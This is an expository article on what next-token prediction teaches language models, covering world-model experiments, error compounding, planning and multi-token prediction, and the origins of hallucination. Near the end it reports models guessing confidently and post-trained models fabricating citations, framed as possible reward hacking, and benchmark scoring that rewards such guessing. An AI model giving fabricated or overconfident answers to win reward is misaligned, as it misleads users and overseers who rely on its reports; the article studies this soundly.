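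Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. A linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the model's middle and late layers. Placing two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct completion about 4.5 times less likely. Shifting the hidden states in the "true" direction made it more likely again. In Garg's checks, which also support the truth direction, published probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that saw only the wording did no better than chance.

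Whether false statements cluster in ordinary text is less certain. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events labelled as certainly false appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But an event was labelled false if the article presented it as not having happened, so a cancelled summit would count as a false event even in an accurate report. In the artificial texts, "true" means only the attribute that most often follows a subject, so a model that learned from a widespread misconception could represent it as true.

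### Taxi routes without a coherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the strongest experimental case against world models, though it starts with a proof in their favour. Vafa, Chen and colleagues consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence, it has recovered all the rules. But a model that is almost always right may have recovered none of them. In their example game, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until the columns are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one-seventh contains no information about the board, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

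They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Another learned from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The team used stricter tests to find out whether the models had learned a map:

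| Training routes | Same place recognised | Different places told apart | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The team tested whether a model recognises the same place by taking two routes to one intersection, with the same destination, and checking whether it allowed the same continuations after both. To test whether it tells places apart, they took the continuations that are legal from one place but not from another and measured how many of them it identified. They created the detours by replacing 10% of the model's turns with random legal ones. Without detours, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid.

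The map the team drew from the random-walk model's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

The poor results of the first two models on detours are compatible with the sufficient-state argument. A driver who always takes the shortest route never makes a random turn, so the training text contains no examples of what follows one. A predictor could have the lowest possible loss on that text and still fail completely after a detour. Random walks include every legal turn, and the model trained on them handled detours well. The 50% for recognising the same place is a real shortfall, because an ideal predictor would score 100%. The random-walk model also had the most training text, 4.7 billion tokens, but quantity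 alone is unlikely to explain its results. The model trained on altered street lengths had 14 times as much text as the one trained on ordinary shortest routes, with the same 1.5 billion parameters, and did no better.

The same contrast appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Othello-GPT, which was trained on random games, and to a version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. Othello-GPT did well and kept making legal moves when the team interfered with its choices. The championship version did poorly and failed immediately under the same interference. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain much less information about the rules.

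### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shape of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would take the same step. They trained one with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs.

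Under Newton's law, the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula for the model's output was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. Each of five samples gave a different formula. The same method found Newton's law every time when the team applied it to a predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

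In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to how positions were turned into tokens. The original model split each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated random embeddings, so the model has to learn from data that they are close together. In the trained model, a linear map from the embeddings explained only about 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

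Liu and colleagues therefore trained new models on continuous coordinates, with some random noise added to make them more robust. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | Force readable from the hidden states (R²) | Shape of the ellipse readable (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

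R² is the share of variation explained. Models with a context of two positions encoded something close to Newton's forces, while those with a context of 100 encoded Kepler's ellipses. The models with longer contexts also made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

This fits the sufficient-state argument better than the original result suggested. In these simulations, all planets orbit the same fixed mass, so the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the rest of the orbit. A model that tracks both has enough information to predict the orbit, so representing the force separately would not lower the loss. Newton's law is more valuable to a physicist because it also applies to falling apples and colliding stars, but the training data included nothing like that. The reply does not directly repeat the original experiment, because its models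 minimised squared error instead of predicting tokens. A linear probe could read the forces from the new models, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the models used them.

The findings also depend on how a model is tested. Vafa and colleagues examined what a model learns when fine-tuned on a new task, whereas researchers use probes to examine what is already in its hidden states. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a model to test it can corrupt the learned physics the test is meant to find.

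Vafa and colleagues' tests on Othello also seem to contradict the probe results. When they fine-tuned models on small new tasks, the models often gave the same answer for different boards that had the same legal next moves. When they fine-tuned models to output the board, the models often produced a wrong board with the correct legal next moves. These findings can be consistent with the probe results, because the hidden states can contain the full board even if the set of legal moves is easier to learn from. An ideal predictor would still need the full board, because two positions with the same legal moves now can have different ones later.

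### Form and meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on form (the words themselves) cannot learn meaning, which connects words to something outside language. No result on Othello could settle this objection. In the paper's thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It can make small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus has no useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

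The coin example partly supports this. A perfect predictor of the tosses must represent two possibilities and how likely each is. But the same sequence could record a coin, a faulty switch or a voter's choices, and nothing in the sequence shows which. A model can therefore learn how a hidden state affects the text without learning what that state is. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) gives a related result about embeddings. If a model predicts accurately, the distance between the embeddings of two sufficiently common tokens reflects how similar their contexts are. Even so, many different sets of representations give equally good predictions.

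Ordinary text contains far more structure than a list of coin tosses because people write about things in the world and how they interact. Garg re-examined a finding by Gurnee and Tegmark that the hidden states of Llama 2, an older Meta model, encode the coordinates of named places. Spelling alone predicts the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61, since names in the same region often look alike. Probes trained to predict coordinates from the hidden states recovered between 63% and 77% of what spelling left unexplained, but within New York City they did no better than spelling. A model can therefore learn roughly how places are arranged without seeing a map. However, a researcher still needs a list of real coordinates to fit the probe and connect that arrangement to the Earth, so Bender and Koller could accept the result and keep their conclusion.

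Philosophers have continued this debate with Othello-GPT as the main example. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes it as having an internal model of the rules and the board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) responds to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who cited the Othello experiments as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. The paper accepts that Othello-GPT has a board representation that affects its predictions, but argues that calling this a "world model" doesn't justify attributing any broader understanding.

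Bender and Koller's premise also applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. The pretraining data of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash includes images, and reinforcement learning can reward a model when the code it writes runs. Images and these rewards both give a model evidence about things outside text, although neither comes from predicting text.

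## Does training on the next token make a model short-sighted?

Critics often argue that a model trained to predict one token at a time must plan badly. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, blame next-token prediction for poor long-term planning, errors that build up over long outputs and wasted computation. Such criticism tends to combine three claims that need separate evidence: that small errors compound as a model writes, that training doesn't reward a model for preparing for anything beyond the next token, and that training on correct text can keep a model from learning to plan at all.

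### Do errors compound?

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each token. The chance that a text of n tokens contains no errors is then 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 tokens and 13% for 200. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument well known. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) gave the chance of a correct answer as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance of an error at each token, and concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. He repeated in September 2025 that models of this kind are "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

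A common reply is that most texts have many acceptable continuations. This applies to versions of the argument that count any departure from a single reference answer as an error, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's formalisation does. LeCun's version already allows for many continuations, because e is the chance that a token takes the text outside the set of all correct answers.

The formula also doesn't specify how large e is. Half of all answers are correct at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens if e is 1% and about 6,900 if it is 0.01%. Better prediction lowers e, and halving e doubles that length, so the formula alone doesn't show that the problem is unfixable.

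A more serious weakness is the assumption that e is the same at every token. The exact probability of a correct answer is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_n)

where each e_i is the chance of an error at token i if everything before it is correct. This product shrinks exponentially only if the later error rates stay above some fixed level, and they may not. Imagine a model that understands 95% of questions and answers them perfectly, but gets 20% of tokens wrong on the rest. On average 1% of its tokens are wrong, yet 95% of its 200-token answers are flawless. A long correct beginning is evidence that the model has understood the question, so the chance of a first error falls as the answer goes on.

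*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related argument, that errors concentrate in a few key tokens on which the rest of the text depends. With k key tokens out of n, the chance of a correct answer becomes

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n−k)

Concentrating errors in a few key tokens doesn't help by itself. If a 200-token answer has ten key tokens with a 20% error rate and the other tokens are always right, the average error rate is still 1%, and the chance of a flawless answer is 11%, slightly lower than the 13% for evenly spread errors. At 400 tokens, evenly spread errors leave a 1.8% chance, while an answer that still has only ten key tokens has an 11% chance. The reply works only if key tokens make up a smaller share of the text as it gets longer. That seems plausible for a long explanation of one idea, but less so for a long proof in which every step is a new decision.

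Models can also correct themselves. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems that check their own output. A commenter on the essay *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows. Even if a model goes wrong at 1% of tokens and has only a 5% chance of recovering at each token after that, it is on track about 83% of the time, however long the text. This helps only with errors that later text can repair, so it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

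Bachmann and Nagarajan note that if the model predicts each step well, a separate program could also check its answers for errors and have it try again. If each attempt has a 13% chance of being flawless, at least one of 16 independent attempts would be flawless about 90% of the time.

Errors compound in any process that takes many fallible steps, however it was trained, so compounding is weak evidence about whether next-token prediction teaches a model to ignore the future.

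### How later losses shape earlier hidden states

Training on the next token can lead a transformer to compute more at a position than it needs to predict that token. The loss at each position scores only the next-token prediction, but during backpropagation, attention carries errors from later positions back to earlier ones.

Write ℓ_j for the loss at position j, and θ_i for the parameters as the model uses them at position i. The parameters are the same everywhere, so the full gradient adds up their effects at every position. Leaving out the division by the number of tokens, it is

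Σ_i [ slope of ℓ_i for θ_i + Σ_{j>i} slope of ℓ_j for θ_i ]

The first term improves the prediction at position i itself. The second changes what the model computes at position i so that all later predictions improve. Because of the causal mask, losses at earlier positions don't appear.

In the story about Mr Quill, suppose that one number in the hidden state at the first "Quill" has no effect on the prediction made there. At the second "Mr", an attention layer copies this number with a weight of 0.91 and adds it to the logit for "Quill". If the model gives "Quill" a probability of 0.2 at that point, the error at the logit is −0.8, and the slope for the earlier number is −0.8 × 0.91, or −0.73. Training therefore raises the earlier number because it helps predict a token 300 tokens later, even though it doesn't help predict the next one.

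### What happens without that gradient

Experiments are needed to determine how much models rely on this signal. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why earlier hidden states help later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, which happens to be useful later too. After "New", for example, a hidden state that helps predict "York" also helps predict whether "City" will follow.

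To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, blocking the gradient from each position's loss into the hidden states at earlier positions. These models could still attend to earlier positions, but training did not push them to compute anything there for use at later ones.

They first used an artificial task that makes preparation valuable. The model reads a series of random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. At each position it must usually repeat the current number, but with probability p it must instead output

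sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})

The input includes a signal for which of the two applies. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network. It is much easier to compute one sine at each position and add them up when needed, even though the sine of the current number never helps with the current output. The two-layer models had these losses, divided by p so that the rows are comparable:

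| Chance that the sum is needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A model that always answered zero would score 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sum. In the ordinary models, linear probes found the sine of each number at that number's own position after the first layer. They found it even when the sum was needed only 1% of the time, which left about 90% of the sines unused.

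Ordinary text gave a much weaker result. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters on passages of 64 tokens. The held-out loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model to make only the current prediction, using earlier hidden states from the ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens made the ordinary model's current predictions at most slightly less accurate.

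"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models. In further experiments with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. However, those models started from ordinary pretrained copies, and the 64-token passages were too short for much long-range preparation.

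Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a far larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, also in passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap may be larger partly because of how they cut the gradient. In Wu and colleagues' version of myopic training, later losses could still adjust the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values, so the model could learn what to read from the past. Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal as well, so their models may have been worse at using context in general, not only at preparing information for later tokens. Even so, probes could identify parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both kinds of model, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching.

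Rofin and colleagues also describe a third way a model can learn to represent something that doesn't help predict the next token. Because the same parameters process every position, a computation that is useful at one position also runs at others where it isn't. This helps explain the mixed results on Othello in the previous section. The immediate loss had no measurable effect on how well the model represented squares that don't affect the legal next moves, but later losses and shared parameters both improved those representations. The model therefore learned these squares too, but less reliably than the ones that determine the next move.

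### Evidence of plans in trained models

A hidden state can contain information about tokens several positions ahead without the model having planned for them. Wyatt and colleagues cite research in which simple probes of a six-billion-parameter model predicted two or three tokens ahead, and they take it as proof of multi-step planning. But the probes would also succeed if the features the model computes to predict the next token happened to be useful for predicting later ones. In Google's Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues found that the features that most affected later predictions, relative to their effect on the next one, contributed less than other features to a linear predictor of future tokens. The information a probe can read about future tokens therefore seems to be largely different from the information the model prepares for later use.

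How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's processing of a prompt carries about its later decisions. This information dropped off quickly after the next token in text generated from a formal grammar, but stayed level or rose in path-finding tasks.

The best-known evidence for planning in a large model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features representing "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that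 led up to "green".

This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the representation changed the line. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of next-token prediction. The result also doesn't require pre-caching in Wu and colleagues' sense, because planning a rhyme can help the model predict the next token. Poets choose the words of a line to arrive at its rhyme, so a model that has already computed a likely rhyme can better predict even the line's first word.

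Where predicting the next token differs from keeping information for later, the two jobs may compete for space in the same hidden state. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by adding an extra position after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra position and discards that hidden state once it is more than 64 tokens old, while the original position keeps information for later use. This lowered the held-out loss at all five model sizes they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

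The extra position also gives the model more computation. A control with the same computation that did not separate the two jobs lowered the loss by 0.021 at the smallest model size and 0.048 at the largest. Separating the jobs therefore lowered the loss by about another 0.02, though it accounted for a larger share of the improvement on most tests with text from other sources. Each training step took up to twice as long. Present and future predictions do appear to compete, but at these model sizes the competition raises the loss only slightly.

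### The path-star task

None of this refutes the third claim. Even if gradient can flow from later losses to earlier positions, it may not carry any useful signal. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple path-finding task to demonstrate the problem. Several separate paths lead out from a central node, and the model must write the path that ends at a given goal.

Take a graph with two arms, 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8. The prompt lists the six edges in random order and gives 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. Under teacher forcing, the model makes each prediction with the correct earlier nodes in front of it:

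| Answer so far | Next node | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the path back from 8 to 1 to 5 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Find the edge that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Find the edge that starts at 1 |

Only the first choice requires planning. After that, the model can look up the previous node in the list of edges and copy the node that follows it, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

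The shortcut is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, the model assigns the later nodes probabilities close to 1. Their errors at the logits are then close to zero, so almost no gradient from them reaches the earlier positions. This removes the training signal that could have taught the model to trace the path backwards one edge at a time.

The first choice still has a high loss, but it is hard to reduce gradually because a model that gets even one backward step wrong ends up at an unrelated node and does no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first choice alone grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, five steps with ten candidate operations each give 100,000 combinations, only one of which is right.

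The researchers trained several models, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs but chose the first node of a new graph at random, so they solved about half of the graphs with two arms and a fifth of those with five. To check for the shortcut, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node. In almost every case the model followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

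The same architectures could learn the task when the answer was written backwards. Only one edge leads back from 8, to 1, and only one leads back from 1, to 5, so every prediction is a simple lookup. The failure is therefore not due to a limit on what the network can represent. Training doesn't find the planning solution, even though it has the lower loss. Guessing between two arms gives a loss of 0.69 nats on the first choice, while tracing the path would give a loss of zero.

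How far this extends to natural text is uncertain. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels may learn to write resolutions that follow from the backstory without learning to choose the backstory with a resolution in mind. Larger pretrained models also do better on the original task. In *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a three-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary next-token training solved graphs with two or five arms of five nodes, but still guessed on graphs with 20 arms and on graphs with two arms of ten nodes.

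The task also requires the model to give its first step without writing out any working. If the training text traced the path back from the goal before giving the answer, each step would again be a simple lookup.

### Predicting several tokens at once

The most direct remedy is to stop the model from relying on the revealed answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer with dummy tokens during training, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. This was too hard on most types of graph, and the models could not fit even the training data. On some of the easier types, they learned to solve new graphs, and they learned to predict the later nodes before the earlier ones.

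Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The model still sees the correct text so far, but additional output layers predict the tokens two, three or more positions ahead, and the loss includes their errors. When generating text, the model can use only its ordinary next-token output. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Models that predicted one extra token reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while ordinary models stayed at 50% however much data they had.

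They also tested puzzles in which the model should work out the whole solution before it writes the first token. In Countdown, it must combine given numbers to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds.

| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
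| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The improvement is very large on 3-SAT and modest on Countdown. Blocking the shortcut can't fully explain such gains. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every node, where following the last edge is never enough. Ordinary models could learn this task with more data or parameters, but multi-token models usually did better.

The researchers explain the advantage with a two-layer model and the smallest possible graph, which has two arms and three nodes on each path (start, middle and goal). The prompt ends with the goal and then the start, and the model must predict the middle node. One solution resembles an induction head in reverse. The first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so the goal's entry in the list of edges also stores the middle node that precedes it. The second layer finds that entry and retrieves the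 middle node from it.

With ordinary training, the second layer initially attends to all positions equally. The gradient that passes through it pushes the first layer away from attending to the previous token, which the solution requires, and towards attending to wherever in the edge list the middle node might be. A loss on the token two positions ahead gives the first layer a much clearer signal. That token is the goal, which always comes just before the start in the prompt, so the model can predict it perfectly by attending to the previous token. Once the first layer has learned to do this, the second layer has an easy matching problem.

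The proof depends on a heavily simplified transformer in which the extra output reads directly from the first layer, but Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer model on larger graphs. It is still unclear how much of this applies to ordinary text.

Multi-token prediction can also teach a model steps that don't exist. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurred in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so a link from A to either one helps the model predict E two steps ahead. The researchers reduced such errors in larger models by also training the predicted hidden states to match those the model later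 computes.

### Changing the order of the text

Thankaraj and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and changed the data. In half the training examples, they copied a later part of the answer to an earlier point, between two special markers. For the graph above, the answer might become 7, [1], 5, 1, 8. The model can predict the inserted 1 by going back one edge from the goal, and then predict 5 by going back one more, so it no longer has to do the whole search in one step to make the first choice.

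They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 examples of each kind of graph. When the inserted passages varied at random, it solved new graphs at these rates:

| Graph | Ordinary data | Reordered data | Reordered data, model writes its own hint first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 100% | 100% |
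| 2 arms of 10 nodes | 50% | 50% | 91% |

On the shorter graphs, the model no longer needed the hint when generating an answer, so the reordered examples had taught it to make the first choice directly. For stories written without a hint, however, GPT-4 preferred those from the model trained on reordered data in only 40% of comparisons. The method did make it easier to steer a story towards a chosen event. Difficult choices are also much harder to identify in a novel than in a graph, where the researchers knew exactly where the choice was.

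Diffusion language models don't generate text from left to right. Wyatt and colleagues describe them as refining all positions of an output together over several rounds. In the masked version, training hides random tokens, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. Some examples of the path above would show 1 and hide 5, which would train the model on a single backward step by itself. Others would show 5 and hide 1, so the model could still use the forward shortcut there, but it couldn't solve every example that way.

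This flexibility comes with a tradeoff between speed and coherence in generation. When a diffusion model fills in several tokens in the same round, it chooses each independently of the others. If both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would fit, it may write "New Angeles". Filling in one token per round avoids such clashes but loses the speed advantage of working in parallel.

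## Which errors come from the objective itself?

The models that guessed on path-finding graphs had a higher loss than necessary, so better training could have corrected them without changing what the loss rewards. Other errors result from predicting text well. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

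### Facts that appear only once

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, so knowing a million other birthdays doesn't help anyone work it out. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a well-calibrated base model must get a certain share of such facts wrong, even if its training text contains no errors. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time.

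Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and in 200 of those cases the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text. To estimate how often new text will give an unfamiliar birthday, we can remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random. There is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday, so about 20% of the birthdays in new text of the same kind should be new to the model. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

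For those people the model can only guess among 365 dates, so its error rate over all birthdays is about

0.20 × 364/365 = 0.199

which is almost exactly the share of mentions that appear once.

The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but the loss penalizes that wherever the text gives a date. If we treat each date as one token, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. A model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the other 1% over the dates has a loss of 10.5 nats. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to spread its probability over the dates instead of writing "I don't know". When the model generates text, one of those dates is sampled and appears in the output with no sign of uncertainty.

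The full result has a term for calibration:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The bound need not hold for a badly calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

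Cross-entropy loss pushes base models towards calibration. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 70% to a group of statements that make up 60% of the text. If the group's logits all shift together, the slope of the loss equals the gap of 0.1, just as it would for a single logit. Training therefore lowers the group's total probability until it reaches 60%.

The 2025 paper also extends the argument beyond arbitrary facts by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and a model accepts a statement if it gives it a high enough probability. Then, apart from small corrections and miscalibration,

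error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

In the birthday example, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones for 20% of the valid statements. If it rejects all of those statements, it misclassifies 10% of the whole test, which again gives a 20% error rate when it generates text. The inequality also covers errors with other causes, such as a model that is badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because its input is tokens, not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

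Experiments broadly support the link between hallucination and facts seen only once in training. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple models of word pairs on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%, but it stayed below that share because miscalibration also rose. The researchers then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those facts. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations.

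Real base models are also well calibrated, at least on questions with short answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in which different wordings of the same answer counted as one answer. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were not well calibrated, and neither was a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

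The bound doesn't explain every invented fact. Country capitals come up so often that the bound predicts no errors on them, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also tend to recur in catalogues, CVs and other people's references, and models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

### Why models still guess after post-training

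Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" to some extent, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Developers choose data and methods that raise these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

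To measure the effect, Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 factual questions. They then added a simple safeguard: the model answered twice, and if it judged the two answers inconsistent, it declined to answer. The published scores imply these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
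| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed far more wrong answers than right ones, yet it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 3 points sets the threshold at 75%. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. For the zero-penalty case, they changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers. However, all four models were overconfident, and without the safeguard they would have scored higher at penalties of 3 and 9 by never answering.

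*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that this account assumes a model can detect when it lacks the information to answer. It argues that hallucination comes from the nature of generative language models, and that better incentives would change their behaviour without grounding them in facts. Recent results count against the strong form of this objection. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores factual recall as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero on the original version (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

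A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less, though. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Judging by its score, it answers about 12% wrongly and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. When it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. That rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a model can evidently learn to hold back without knowing much. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

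Later training can also introduce errors, such as fabricated citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models. It lowered the rate in the three original base models but raised it in a fourth that was added later. Post-training may have rewarded answers that merely look well sourced, but Naboulsi found this unproven. The models may simply have been following the instruction to provide sources. In either case, next-token prediction on its own doesn't account for most of these fabricated citations.

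### A familiar answer in place of the right one

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The likelihood of the sentence shouldn't matter, because each message has only one correct answer. GPT-4's wrong answers included well-known sayings, such as "We are what we repeatedly do". One test message decodes to "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on", and a model that relies on familiar text will tend to write "thinking" instead of "thanking".

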